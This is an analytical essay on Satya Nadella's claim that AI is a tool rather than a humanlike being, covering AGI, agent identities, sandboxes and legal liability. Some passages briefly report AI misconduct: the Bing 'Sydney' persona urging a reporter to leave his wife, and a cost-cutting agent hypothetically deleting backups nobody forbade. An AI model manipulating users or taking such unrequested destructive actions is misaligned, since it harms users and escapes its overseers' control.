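# Satya Nadella on treating AI as a tool and not as a humanlike being

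## What did Nadella say about humanlike AI, and what was he responding to?

Satya Nadella has been chief executive of Microsoft since 2014. He joined the company in 1992 and is the third person to hold the job, after Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer, according to a profile by Stanford's business school. Under him, Microsoft has built artificial intelligence into much of what it sells, mostly under the name Copilot, which covers assistants for office work, programming and personal use. Copilot has relied heavily on technology from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. *Microsoft seeks to be AI’s center of gravity again* (Herrera, 2026) dates the alliance between the two companies to 2019. By May 2024, Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, according to *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella is facing the AI arms race with urgency* (Brady and Gordon, 2024).

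That month Nadella told Bloomberg Television that he disliked anthropomorphizing AI and thought of it as a tool. Anthropomorphizing something means treating it as human when it is not, whether in how people describe it, how they design it or what they believe about it. Nadella's position, the tool view for short, is that AI is an instrument people use for their own ends, however capable it becomes. He made the comments a week after OpenAI publicly demonstrated an AI that laughed, sang and seemed to flirt.

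### May 2024

OpenAI's demonstration introduced a voice assistant running on GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text. The assistant could change its tone on request to sound more emotional, and OpenAI said it could understand emotions and express feelings of its own. At several points the voice appeared to flirt with the employee using it on stage, according to Bloomberg's written report, which The Star (2024) carried in full as *Microsoft’s Satya Nadella wants us to stop treating AI like humans*.

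Fortune (2024) reported that many viewers joked about *Her*, the 2013 film in which a man falls in love with an AI system voiced by Scarlett Johansson. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had invited the comparison by posting the word "her" around the launch. Many listeners also thought Sky, one of the assistant's five voices, sounded like Johansson.

Johansson thought so too. On 20 May, hours after OpenAI announced that it would pause Sky, she issued a statement, reported in Gerut (2024), *Scarlett Johansson said she was forced to hire legal counsel*. She said Altman had asked her the previous September to voice the system and had told her that her voice could help people feel comfortable with the changes AI was bringing. She declined. When she heard the demonstration she was "shocked, angered and in disbelief", and her lawyers wrote to the company twice. OpenAI denied imitating her and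 said Sky's voice belonged to another professional actress. Altman said the company had cast that actress before he approached Johansson. Whether or not Sky imitated her, the pitch Johansson describes is a clear case of deliberately making AI humanlike to put people at ease.

On the morning of Monday, 20 May, Nadella opened the launch of a new class of Windows computers on Microsoft's campus in Redmond. Emily Chang interviewed him the same day for Bloomberg's *Microsoft CEO Nadella on AI PC Plans, Taking on Apple, Fostering Competition* (2024). The timing does not suggest that he was commenting on Johansson's complaint, since her statement came out only that day, and RTTNews' *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Shares His Views On AI* (2024) noted that he did not discuss the dispute.

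It is harder to tell whether he was responding to OpenAI. Bloomberg's reporters described "a subtly different view" from that of OpenAI, Microsoft's partner, while The Decoder, in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI should not be called AI*, called it "a pointed counterargument". The milder reading fits the evidence better. None of the quoted remarks names OpenAI or its assistant, and Microsoft had promised GPT-4o's voice to its own customers that same morning. In *Introducing Copilot+ PCs* (Nadella and Mehdi, 2024), Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft executive who shared the stage with Nadella, played a recording of a developer talking to Copilot during a game of Minecraft, "like he would with a friend". The Copilot voice said it was doing great, told the developer to run from a zombie, and afterwards said, "Whew, that was a close one". Nadella is unlikely to have opened that event if he meant to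 rebuke humanlike voices.

### What the remarks claim

Nadella's remark, "I don't like anthropomorphizing AI," doesn't explain why he dislikes it. Bloomberg's reporters defined anthropomorphizing as describing AI with verbs and nouns usually reserved for people. By their definition, the remark is about language. Nadella may have thought that such language misleads users, flatters the machines, or is simply silly.

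His alternative was "I sort of believe it's a tool." The "sort of" looks like a hedge, but it is probably just how he talks. In an interview with Inskeep (2023), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella discusses the promise and potential perils of AI*, he said that AI had "just sort of" become part of people's lives, and he plainly did not doubt it. To call a thing a tool is to say that it serves somebody's purpose. How powerful the thing may become is another matter, as is how long it may work unattended, and Nadella defined neither limit that day. (Later he would explain the word by way of human authority and legal liability.)

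Nadella conceded that AI "has got intelligence, if you want to give it that moniker," but added that "it's not the same intelligence that I have". He is saying that the two differ in kind, without ranking them. That would be true even if a system outdid him at every task in his working day, so he isn't predicting that AI will stay below human ability. He doesn't mention consciousness in the reported remarks. Saying "it's a tool" would seem to settle whether an AI system feels anything, or could have interests that deserve moral consideration, only to someone who already assumes that a tool cannot be conscious.

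Nadella also called "artificial intelligence" one of the most unfortunate names and wished that people had chosen "different intelligence". He explained that he already had a mind of his own and did not "need any artificial intelligence". He seems to take "artificial" to mean a substitute for his own mind. But his replacement is an odd choice for someone who wants less human language about machines. Of his remarks that day, it fits least well with calling AI a tool. It drops the reminder that somebody made the technology, keeps "intelligence", a word people use of themselves, and could equally describe an animal or an extraterrestrial.

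Bloomberg paraphrased Nadella's last remark as saying that he wants AI software to help when he wants it, and quoted his comment, "That's, I think, the ideal relationship." By this standard, the user decides when the help begins, so software designed to attract attention for its own sake would not qualify. It is less clear whether software that acts on a guess about what the user wants would qualify. At the launch that morning, Nadella had praised computers that "can actually anticipate what we want".

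### Words, design and belief

People use "anthropomorphizing" to mean three different practices, which don't always occur together. The first is describing software in human terms, as when engineers say that a model "learns" without meaning that it learns as a person does. The second is designing a product to seem human, as when a company gives it a woman's name, a warm voice and a laugh. The third is believing that the product feels things or cares about its users. A user can enjoy a flirtatious voice without believing that the product has feelings, and another can become convinced that a plain text program is conscious.

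Nadella's remarks are most directly about words, both in his dislike, as Bloomberg explained it, and in his complaint about the name. He also addressed belief to some extent. Bloomberg reported him as saying that users need to be mindful that the abilities AI displays are not human intelligence. This warns against a mistaken belief about what kind of intelligence the software has, but does not address the belief that it has feelings.

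Nadella said almost nothing about design. A Google executive did address it in the same Bloomberg article, saying that it was possible to build AI tools that "show emotion" but that Google preferred to concentrate on being helpful and useful. The Decoder inferred that Nadella objected to humanlike design, writing that OpenAI was doing exactly what he criticizes by making its voice sound emotional. The inference is understandable, since a person who objects to talking about software as if it were human might well object to making software sound human. But Microsoft's conduct counts against it. Nadella himself introduced Copilot that morning as "your everyday companion", and the company announced an "AI teammate" the same week.

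He also went against his own preference about words at the launch. He described the whole history of modern computing as a search for computers "that understand us", which is anthropomorphizing by Bloomberg's explanation of the term.

### The record before 2024

Nadella had used nearly the same phrase as "understands us" in November 2023, at a summit of business leaders in San Francisco, so it was not a slip. *Microsoft's Satya Nadella sets record straight on AI in Biden summit* (Liedtke and Ortutay, 2023) quotes him as saying that "we finally have a technology that understands us, not the other way around". His previous sentence was about using natural language to interact with computers, and he joined the two with "that is". So "understands" meant, roughly, that people could now speak to a computer in ordinary English and no longer had to learn its commands. His next claim is harder to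 read this modestly. He said computers would increasingly "see and interpret our intent" and make sense of the world.

A month later, he described AI to Inskeep as "a reasoning engine" and insisted on human control. He said Microsoft had designed its product "as a copilot, not as an autopilot", and that people should treat its output as a first draft. When Inskeep told him that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had credited him with a nonexistent book of poems, Nadella answered that designers had to teach people to correct such mistakes, and that the technology had to improve. Asked about a future device that thought it could run Microsoft better than he could, he said he did not worry about technology replacing him and hoped it would take the drudgery out of work. In this interview he already expressed most of his view of AI as a tool, but not his dislike of describing it in human terms.

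Nadella was already using the word "tools" in September 2016. In a keynote that Microsoft published as *Satya Nadella: Microsoft Ignite 2016*, he told an audience of IT professionals that "we are not pursuing AI to beat humans at games". The aim was to equip people and institutions "with tools of AI" to solve the problems they chose. Fortune took the line about games as a dig at Google and IBM, whose systems had beaten people at Go and on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It probably was, but Nadella was also stating a principle, that AI should be judged by what people manage to do with it. He had made the point more briefly a month earlier in O'Reilly's *Intelligent agents, augmented reality, and the future of productivity* (2016), where he described AI as augmentation and spoke of a "race with the machine".

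Nadella's essay for Slate that year comes closest to "different intelligence". Callaham's *Satya Nadella offers his thoughts on building helpful artificial intelligence* quotes the passage. Nadella wrote that humans have creativity, empathy, emotion, physicality and insight, and that these can be mixed with the computing power of AI, which reasons over large amounts of data and recognizes patterns more quickly. He listed emotion among the human qualities, and eight years later OpenAI demonstrated an AI that performed it.

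Microsoft's products never consistently fit Nadella's view of AI as a tool. A good deal of the 2016 keynote was about Cortana, a digital assistant named after a female-looking AI character in the *Halo* video games. Nadella called Cortana "it", though he also said that it "knows you deeply", including your family and work. Laura Jones of the Cortana team, who gave the demonstration, said "she", and told the audience that Cortana "always has my back". Whatever Nadella thought about the words used for AI, he was the main promoter of a humanlike product that, by his count, 133 million people were using each month.

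Bloomberg's article cited Cortana to show that Microsoft had itself given AI programs human personalities. It also mentioned Tay, a short-lived Twitter chatbot from 2016, and Sydney, the "rogue persona" of the Bing chatbot. Microsoft chose and advertised Cortana's character, but Sydney became notorious for behavior no product team would have wanted, such as trying to get a *New York Times* reporter to leave his wife. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalled that episode when he interviewed Nadella in February 2025, and asked how Microsoft would avoid something similar with far more powerful systems. Nadella replied that nobody writes software "and then just let it go". Companies monitor it for attacks and faults, he said, and AI would need the same treatment, along with research on alignment, the work of making a system's behavior match what people intend. This approach applies the tool view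 to a persona by treating it as a defect to detect and repair. That is a sensible policy for the manufacturer, but it does less for users, since calling Bing a tool would not have changed what the reporter read on his screen.

Nadella described AI as a tool, but he also thought it could go badly wrong. "Runaway A.I., if it happens, is a real problem," he said on CBS in February 2023 (Fortune, 2023).

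Nadella's statement that is hardest to reconcile with treating AI as a tool comes from his 2017 book *Hit Refresh*. He wrote that "one might also say that we're birthing a new species", and that there might be no ceiling on how intelligent it could become. If that was his considered opinion, he had changed his mind almost completely by 2024, because calling AI a species is very different from calling it a tool.

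The wording suggests something weaker. "One might also say" offers a description without adopting it, and "also" implies that there is at least one other. Nadella had treated speculation this way before. In the Slate essay, he wrote that the singularity, the supposed moment when computer intelligence surpasses human intelligence, might arrive by 2100 or might be science fiction, "depending on whom you listen to". His own statements when the book came out also point away from a new species. "Let's make that first design choice to augment human capability," he urged in an interview carried by TechCentral. At the London launch, according to Microsoft, he wanted empathy embedded in AI from the moment of its creation, which could mean considerate engineers or machines that act considerately. The species sentence is weak evidence that Nadella ever believed AI was a form of life, though he was willing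 to print the idea under his own name.

Patel read the sentence back to him in 2025. Nadella replied that Mustafa Suleyman, who had become head of Microsoft AI in 2024, had used the term more recently. He neither defended the claim nor said that he had been reporting other people's views. He then changed the subject to trust, which he said had to come first, "before we claim it is something as big as a species".

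## What does he mean by a tool, and why does he dismiss talk of AGI?

Nadella gave his fullest explanation of the word "tool" in two long interviews with Dwarkesh Patel, in February and November 2025. He had not explained it in May 2024. In both interviews, Patel pressed him about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all or nearly all the intellectual work people can do. The term has no agreed definition, which Nadella emphasizes.

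### Amplifiers and angels

Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, interviewed Nadella together in November for *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. Dylan Patel remarked that Nadella sounded unlike the "AI bro" who announces that AGI is coming, and asked him to explain. Nadella answered that AI might be the biggest thing since the Industrial Revolution, but that it was still early. He then borrowed two metaphors from Raj Reddy, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Nadella said Reddy thought AI should be either a "guardian angel" or a "cognitive amplifier". "If I view it that way, I view it as a tool," Nadella said.

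The "should" and the "if" matter because Reddy's metaphors are about what AI ought to do for people, and Nadella seems to be choosing how to treat AI more than reporting a fact about it.

Of the metaphors, only the amplifier suits a tool, because it can only strengthen a signal that somebody else supplies. A guardian angel steps in unasked and generally knows better than the people it watches over. It is also a person of sorts, so it is a strange choice for someone who dislikes anthropomorphizing. Nadella had already used "cognitive amplifier" in February, when Patel asked whether an AI could ever sit on Microsoft's board. He instead described an AI that would keep human board members on topic and remember what they forgot.

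At the end of 2025 he turned the idea into a goal. In *Looking Ahead to 2026*, a post on his blog, sn scratchpad, he asked for an update of "bicycles for the mind", Steve Jobs's phrase for computers, that would treat AI as "a scaffolding for human potential vs a substitute". He wrote that how people choose to apply a model matters more than its power, and he called this a question of product design that the industry still had to answer. He no longer used the image of an angel, but he still referred to "cognitive amplifier tools".

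But a tool can also substitute for a person, as a dishwasher does. Calling AI a tool therefore doesn't imply that it will leave people more capable rather than merely idle, so the blog post adds that promise.

Nadella knows the objection that AI must be "more than a tool" because it does what only humans could do before. He called this "very mystical" and told Patel that many earlier tools had also taken over things only humans did. He is right about that. "Computer," for example, used to be a job title for people who did calculations. But someone might also doubt that AI is a tool because it chooses its own intermediate steps, or because its makers cannot fully explain its behavior, and the history of calculating machines does little to resolve either doubt.

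Patel was not much interested in whether the machine was called a tool or an agent. He asked Nadella to imagine one producing "Satya tokens", output as valuable as Nadella's own, and to say who would get the profit. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write.) Nadella talked about the leverage technology gives people, and pointed out that his interviewers could not run a podcast or a research firm at their present scale without it. His answer describes well a machine that helps him, but Patel had asked about one that could do his job.

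### The work and the worker

Nadella had come closer to answering in February, when Patel asked whether anything would ever automate all cognitive labor, "like anything anybody can do on a computer". Nadella objected to the definition. Cognitive labor "is not a static thing", he said, and people should not confuse knowledge work with the knowledge worker. He said AI could probably automate today's knowledge work. An agent might sort his email, for example, and bring him the three drafts he should review, and reviewing them would be his new work. Patel asked whether AI would ever do that second task too. Nadella said it might, but then "there will be a third thing".

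He expects the worker to become a kind of manager, with "millions of agents" sending notifications and asking for instructions through a new kind of inbox. He does not always maintain the distinction. Earlier in the same interview, he described a person "dealing with all the knowledge workers", meaning the agents.

Patel answered by comparing people to horses. He said a horse still beats a car on some terrain, but nobody employs millions of horses, and perhaps the same will happen to people. Nadella replied that humans have valued "cognitive labor" in its present narrow sense for only about 200 years. He asked why powerful cognitive machines couldn't exist alongside people who keep their "cognitive agency."

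This does not really answer the objection. Horses had a third thing too, when railways created more work hauling goods to and from stations, but motor vehicles eventually took over that work as well. A new task keeps people employed only if, when the task appears, they can do it better or more cheaply than AI, and AGI would by definition do nearly all such tasks well. People might still find work if computing power were scarce and expensive, but that work would not necessarily pay a decent wage.

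Nadella gave a better answer earlier in the conversation, when talking about wages. He said a democracy cannot be stable with "a return on capital and no return on labor", so society will have to value different kinds of work, perhaps including the physical therapist's. He allowed that this might be naive, but people, unlike horses, can vote. His hope for the worker therefore depends more on politics than on the technology. By June 2026, he was telling AI companies that they needed "social permission" and should not present AI as a tool for eliminating jobs, according to *Microsoft CEO has a warning about the AI race* (Revell, 2026).

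### The growth test

Nadella is most scornful about companies that announce they have reached AGI. "Us self-claiming some AGI milestone, that's just nonsensical benchmark hacking to me," he told Patel in February 2025. Benchmarks are standard tests for scoring models, and a developer can often raise a score without making the model much more useful. He proposed a different benchmark, "the world growing at 10%".

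He argued that if AI resembles the Industrial Revolution, it should produce similar economic growth. He mentioned "10%, 7%" and then a developed world growing at 5% after inflation. He didn't make clear what the 7% referred to, and he may have been thinking aloud. Patel put the world economy at about $100 trillion, so 10% growth would add $10 trillion in a year. The table applies each of Nadella's rates to that figure, with 3% for comparison. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by ln(1 + g), where g is the yearly growth rate.

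| Yearly growth | Added in the first year | Years to double | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $3 trillion | 23.4 | $134 trillion |
| 5% | $5 trillion | 14.2 | $163 trillion |
| 7% | $7 trillion | 10.2 | $197 trillion |
| 10% | $10 trillion | 7.3 | $259 trillion |

The International Monetary Fund puts world growth in recent years at a little above 3%. If that growth would have happened without AI, AI's contribution in the first year would be closer to $7 trillion than $10 trillion.

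Nadella said he was not an economist, and parts of his economic argument are weak. He told Patel that the developed world grows at about 2%, or zero after inflation, but the usual growth figures already exclude inflation. The Industrial Revolution is also a weaker precedent than he thinks, because economic historians generally estimate that Britain grew by 2% a year or less during it, far below the growth his test requires.

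The test's great strength is that AI companies can't decide for themselves whether they have passed it. Nadella expects the big winners to be the industries that use AI, not the technology companies. He repeated the point at Davos in January 2026, when he said AI would look like a bubble if only technology firms were benefiting, according to The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026).

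The test is a poor way to detect AGI, though. In November 2025 Nadella told Patel that growth from the Industrial Revolution took about 70 years to appear, because firms had to change how they worked, and that AI might do the same in 20 or 25. An AI could therefore do nearly all intellectual work for two decades before it passed. An economy can also pass without AGI, as China's did when it grew by about 10% a year for roughly three decades with hardly any help from AI. Nadella is measuring how widely people put a technology to good use, which matters a great deal but is different from what the technology can do.

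Patel objected that growth of 10% would mean tens of trillions of dollars in new value, and he put all the wages in the world at around $60 trillion. To add that much value, he argued, AI would have to automate or supplement labor on an enormous scale, which probably requires something like AGI. If Patel is right, only AGI could meet the standard Nadella chose, so that standard is not a more sober replacement for AGI. Nadella responded with his point about the return on labor and did not dispute Patel's reasoning.

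He also doesn't seem to expect 10% growth soon. Patel asked why a company that believed in such growth would spend $80 billion on computing capacity and not $800 billion. "That is correct," Nadella said, and explained that supply had to keep some relation to demand.

### Could AGI be a tool?

Nadella judges technology by what its users get from it, both when he calls AI a tool and when he dismisses talk of AGI. The two opinions are compatible, but neither implies the other. Whether a system is a tool depends on whose purposes it serves, while whether it is AGI depends on how much it can do. A system that could do nearly all intellectual work might still be a tool, doing that work at somebody's request. Conversely, a person could believe that AI is a new species and still think that this year's announcements of AGI are hype.

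They would conflict only if AGI had to choose its own ultimate goals, or if people could no longer check and overrule it. Patel's February definition of AGI, the automation of all cognitive labor, requires neither. Nadella also did not say that such a system was impossible. In November he told Patel that Microsoft would build a "world-class superintelligence team". Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task, and Nadella thought reaching it would take perhaps five to eight more breakthroughs.

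Microsoft also had money at stake in the definition of AGI. When Nadella mocked "self-claiming" in February 2025, OpenAI's board had the power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's license did not cover AGI. A premature announcement could have cost Microsoft a lot of money. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, even after AGI. Under another amendment in April 2026, Microsoft's license still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 regardless of its technological progress. Microsoft now has much less to lose if OpenAI declares AGI. Its earlier financial interest is a reason to discount Nadella's scorn somewhat, though it does not make his argument wrong.

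### One model for every job

In November 2025 Patel described a way that AI might catch up with workers in every job at once. Copies of one model could work throughout the economy, learn every job and pool what they learned, which human workers cannot do. People would then have little time to move to new work before AI learned that too. Nadella conceded that if a single model took in all the data and kept learning, "that's game set match and you shut shop", but he did not expect this to happen. He said that customers were using several models, much as they use several kinds of database, and that no model would gain the same advantage in every field and country at once.

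Seven months later he was much less relaxed. In an essay posted on 14 June 2026, he warned of companies giving up their value to "a few models that eat everything they see", according to IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future*. This is close to Patel's objection, although Nadella worried mainly about companies losing their expertise, while Patel worried mainly about one model learning every job.

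Nadella's blog carries the opening of the essay and a later post, sn scratchpad's *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*. In the essay he wrote that this transition "is different than any previous platform shift". Digital systems used to enhance what people could do, he argued, but now people and systems could form "a real cognitive loop" for the first time. He added that what was at stake was "not some digital tool or system and its use" but how organizations go on learning. He did not say that AI had stopped being a tool. But in November he had pointed to earlier technologies to dismiss the idea that AI was more than a tool, and that argument is much weaker if AI differs from all of them.

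### September 2026

On 13 September, Compton (2026), in *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*, reported a new statement by Nadella on X. Nadella was responding to a call for slower AI development from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, according to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*. He wrote that if AI is "not helping humanity and under human control, it's not worth pursuing" (IANS, *AI not worth pursuing unless it helps humanity*, 2026). He welcomed "deliberate pacing" to get alignment right and supported "embedded evaluators", outside assessors who work within AI companies. He also wanted to spread AI's benefits faster, and said that "a handful of entities" could not be left in control of such advanced capabilities. That last concern is reasonable, but it is also convenient for Microsoft, which sells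 access to many companies' models.

Later that month, Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's CEO admits the AI industry is self-obsessed*, quoted Nadella as saying, "I think we are way too self-obsessed." Nadella said that ordinary people want to see the benefits of AI. Endicott countered that Microsoft's own AI leaders kept talking about science-fiction futures. Nadella had made essentially the same complaint about AGI milestones in February 2025, that the industry admires its own progress when it should look at what other people gain.

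So Nadella still judges AI by the same standard, but his account of what AI is has changed. In May 2024 he simply called it a tool. By September 2026 he was treating human control as a condition that superintelligence might fail to meet, which is not a concern with ordinary tools such as spreadsheets. He had worried about runaway AI before, but in his later account developers have to ensure that AI is a tool.

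Nadella's position has shifted further on AGI. He once wanted to see 10% growth before anyone claimed a milestone. He now writes in sn scratchpad of "today's Super Intelligence systems", although world economic growth is still far below 10%.

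## Can AI agents with identities and permissions still be tools?

In the software industry, an agent is an AI system that uses software and data to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Microsoft was already moving toward agents when Nadella called AI a tool. On 21 May 2024, the day after his Bloomberg interview, the company announced Team Copilot, an "AI teammate" that would take notes in meetings, track unresolved questions and, unlike a hammer or a spreadsheet, assign tasks to the people using it.

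The conflict looked sharper in November 2025, when Nadella described two futures to Patel. In one, a person uses Excel and Copilot and steers everything. In the other, a company gives an AI agent its own computer, and the agent works "fully autonomously". Nadella expected Microsoft's business of selling tools to people to become largely one of supplying infrastructure to agents. Microsoft has long sold its office software by the user, and he said the way to think about that business now was "not just per user, it's per agent". Yet he called the autonomous agent "this AI tool", so he evidently thinks an AI can work unattended and still be a tool.

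Charging per agent doesn't imply that agents are staff, since software companies have long charged by the processor or the device. The pricing Nadella later described is also less like paying for a workforce. In June 2026 he told Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, that Microsoft would combine subscriptions per user with charges for usage, because a customer might have a thousand agents running around the clock.

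The name of Microsoft's newest agents is harder to reconcile with Nadella's earlier statements. In 2023 he told Inskeep that Microsoft designed its product "as a copilot, not as an autopilot". On 2 June 2026 Microsoft (2026) introduced a category of agents called Autopilots, which stay on in the background and act "without needing to be prompted each time". The first, Scout, prepares for meetings and deals with scheduling conflicts without asking. Nadella's ideal in May 2024 was software that helps when he wants it, and Scout meets that ideal only if giving permission in advance counts as wanting the help. People do treat a heating timer that way, but in 2023 Nadella told users to regard AI's output as a first draft.

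### What Nadella told Hoffman

Three days after the launch, the investor Reid Hoffman, who was about to leave Microsoft's board, released an interview with Nadella on his podcast, *Possible*. Most people who heard about the interview probably learned of it from Business Insider's *Satya Nadella says AI agents should be treated like employees with identities* (2026).

Nadella said of AI agents, "You need to give them identities, you need to give them sandboxes," and then set policies to govern them. A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment where a program can run without reaching anything else. The comparison of agents to employees appears only in the reporters' own sentences, not in their quotations from Nadella. One of those sentences ends with "he said", so he may have made the comparison in words they did not quote. The podcast's summary of the episode, published by Possible (2026),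 doesn't mention it.

Windows Central's *Satya Nadella says AI agents deserve real "identities"*, which relied on Business Insider's report, took the comparison further. Its photo caption claimed that Nadella wants people to treat agents "like your staff", and its headline changed "need" to "deserve". An agent can need an identity for practical reasons, as a car needs a license plate, but "deserve" suggests that the agent has a claim on its owner. Nadella did not say that in the quoted remarks.

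His other remarks to Hoffman point the opposite way, because they set conditions for agents that few employees would accept. Ghazali (2026), in *Microsoft Has 20 Million Copilot Seats. The Agents Inside Them Are Ungoverned*, quotes him as saying that agents must be "fully inspectable and fully auditable", and that any code they write and run must stay in an environment governed by policy.

Business Insider also reported that Nadella often runs 100 coding agents at once. The number is the reporters' paraphrase, although he did say that "the cognitive load on me managing this is so high". He had used the same figure a few days earlier in Latent Space's *Satya Nadella: No Priors x Latent Space Crossover Special* (2026), a joint episode of two technology podcasts, while explaining why programmers needed a new interface. "I have these hundred agent sessions," he said, and chat was no longer a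 workable way to follow them. He may really run 100 at a time, or he may have used a round number to mean "too many".

### What an identity does

Microsoft keeps its customers' digital identities in Entra, which combines a directory of who and what may use an organization's systems with software that checks each request against it. The directory already included laptops and ordinary programs as well as people, and in May 2025 Microsoft added agents (Microsoft, 2025). When a developer builds an agent with Microsoft's tools, Entra automatically gives it a unique identity, partly to prevent "agent sprawl", in which a company loses track of its agents.

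Suppose a company builds an agent to check travel expenses. Once the agent has an entry in the directory, an administrator can let it read receipts and the travel policy, but not salaries or medical records. If the agent tries to open the salary file, the system can block it, just as it would block an employee without permission. Purview, another Microsoft product, labels the data agents create, so the company can apply its rules to that data too.

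Permissions limit what an agent can reach, while a sandbox limits where its code can run. Microsoft (2026) previewed sandboxes with limits that Windows enforces, so they don't depend on the agent's compliance. Agent 365, which Nadella recommended to Hoffman, combines Entra, Purview and the security product Defender so that administrators can monitor their agents and change the rules in one place. Because each agent has its own identity, the logs can separate its actions from those of the person it works for. According to Cloud Wars, Scout has its own identity so that its work is always attributable to a known entity.

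None of this implies that the agent has an inner life. A laptop in the same directory also has an identity, permissions and a record of its activity. Nadella's terms are administrative, and they fit the view of AI as a tool rather well, since the arrangement is meant to keep the agent within limits that people have set.

These terms also describe things Microsoft sells. Nadella was explaining why customers should buy a bundle when he told Stratechery that anybody with an agent immediately finds that they have to secure it, observe it and put it in a sandbox, and that without the bundle they would be chasing "five different things". The advice is still reasonable, because a company that lets software send email and edit its records needs to know which software did what.

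### Teammates, analysts and Miles

Microsoft's vocabulary for agents goes well beyond administration. In *The agentic future*, published on its blog, Microsoft defines agents as "specialized AI tools", a definition Nadella could have given in May 2024. But it also writes of "human-agent teams" and a future in which people lead teams of agents that "perform core labor with relative autonomy".

Nadella also talks about AI in both ways. He told Patel that Excel would come "with an analyst bundled in", and that "whoever is this AI that is an analyst" should have tools to use. He told Latent Space about building an agent to monitor his "chief of staff autopilot". He also praised the engineers who run the network linking Microsoft's data centers. They deal with more than 500 fiber operators, whose cables get cut and need repair, and built a system of agents to handle the emails and follow-up. Nadella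 said they "even have a character for it", called Miles.

The engineers who built Miles are unlikely to believe that it has feelings. For people who know how a system works, a name can be a harmless convenience, like the names of ships and hurricanes. An office worker who finds a new "teammate" in Teams knows much less about it. The worker's most likely mistake is probably to assume that the software has a human colleague's common sense about which instructions matter most, or will speak up when something looks wrong, rather than to think that it is conscious.

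Nadella warned in 2024 against mistaking AI's abilities for human intelligence, and "teammate" invites that mistake. It gives people a reason to check the work less carefully than they would check the output of a program. How often this happens is a question for experiments, and it may turn out that most people discount the word as marketing. But Nadella was the one who objected to humanlike language, and his company could call the product a meeting assistant at almost no cost. (Microsoft did later call a similar product a "facilitator", which says what it does.)

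### Who answers for the agent

Nadella's best argument for treating AI as a tool is a legal one. In February 2025, Patel asked him whether superhuman intelligence would arrive during his time as chief executive. Nadella replied that the world depends on humans owning property, having rights and being liable. If people delegate more authority to things they use as tools, he said, the law has to settle the consequences. Before it does, he thought, nobody could deploy very powerful systems "unless and until there's someone indemnifying it as a human", meaning someone who agrees to pay for the harm the systems cause.

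He therefore thinks of even the most powerful AI as "essentially working with some delegated authority from some human". An AI may have the authority to spend a company's money, for example, but only because a person with that authority has delegated some of it, and that person or the company remains responsible for the spending. He said no society would accept "AI did that" as an excuse from a human.

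This argument would apply equally to a simple program and to a system that outperformed every employee at Microsoft, because it doesn't depend on what the machine is like inside. Someone who thinks AI might be conscious could also accept it, at least while AI systems have no legal standing.

At least one tribunal has already rejected a company's attempt to blame its AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in British Columbia in 2024, an airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after traveling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay him. This was a small claim about a chatbot that only answered questions, but a court seems unlikely to be more lenient about an agent that had emptied a bank account.

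Patel asked whether some other country might have a more accommodating legal system. Nadella replied that there would always be rogue states and cybercriminals, and that the world knows how to impose consequences on them. His reply is too confident, because sanctions and prosecutions haven't stopped cybercrime, and a country might welcome powerful AI under loose liability rules without being a rogue state.

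It can also be unclear which human is responsible for what an agent does. If Scout sends a confidential file to a competitor, the user might blame the employer's settings, the employer might blame Microsoft, and Microsoft might blame the company that trained the model. Nadella told Patel that deploying AI meant "taking our own liability". But Microsoft says its Autopilots act within the policies "you and your organization set", which puts much of the responsibility on the customer. Ghazali, a business consultant, says so more bluntly: "Microsoft builds the platform. You govern the agents running on it."

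Agent identities help with this only up to a point. A log may show that agent 4471 deleted the customer records, but that alone is only a more precise way of saying "AI did that". To make somebody answerable, the company also has to record who owned the agent and who approved its permissions. Nadella seems to expect a similar difficulty with Autopilots. He told Latent Space that within six months they would be working through the night with "my delegated authority, so to speak", and even with his identity, and that he might then have to ask, "Did I do this work?" If an agent signs in as him, it is hard to tell from the log which of them did the work. According to Ghazali, he said in his keynote at Microsoft's Build conference that week that agents need their own identities even when they act for somebody else.

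Still, people's liability for what an AI does doesn't show that the AI is a tool. Employers are generally liable for what their employees do at work, and owners are often liable for what their dogs do, but employees and dogs aren't tools. Lawyers also use the term "delegated authority" when they talk about agents in the older sense, people who act on behalf of others. If Nadella's argument is right, it does show that people should not escape responsibility by blaming the machine.

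### Tools that choose their own steps

The historian Yuval Noah Harari rejects the word "tool" for AI. In his 2024 book *Nexus*, he argued that AI is an agent because it can make decisions and create new ideas by itself, whereas knives and bombs don't decide whom to kill. At Davos in January 2026, he described AI as a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder.

Something can choose its own steps and still be a tool. A navigation app chooses every turn, and people still call it a tool because the driver chose the destination. But the app chooses only among roads. An agent told to cut a company's computing costs can choose among a huge number of actions, including some that nobody thought to forbid, such as deleting the backups. A person still set the goal, but whether the result serves that person's purposes depends on steps they never saw. So Harari is right that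 AI differs from a knife in an important way, although a machine that makes decisions may still be making them for someone.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most developed case for regarding AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is trivial. They think people can stay in control without approving every step. Engineers already manage complicated systems by giving each part only the access it needs, monitoring it and installing automatic cut-offs, and the essay recommends doing the same with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI, which is close to Nadella's picture of a worker with an inbox full of messages from agents.

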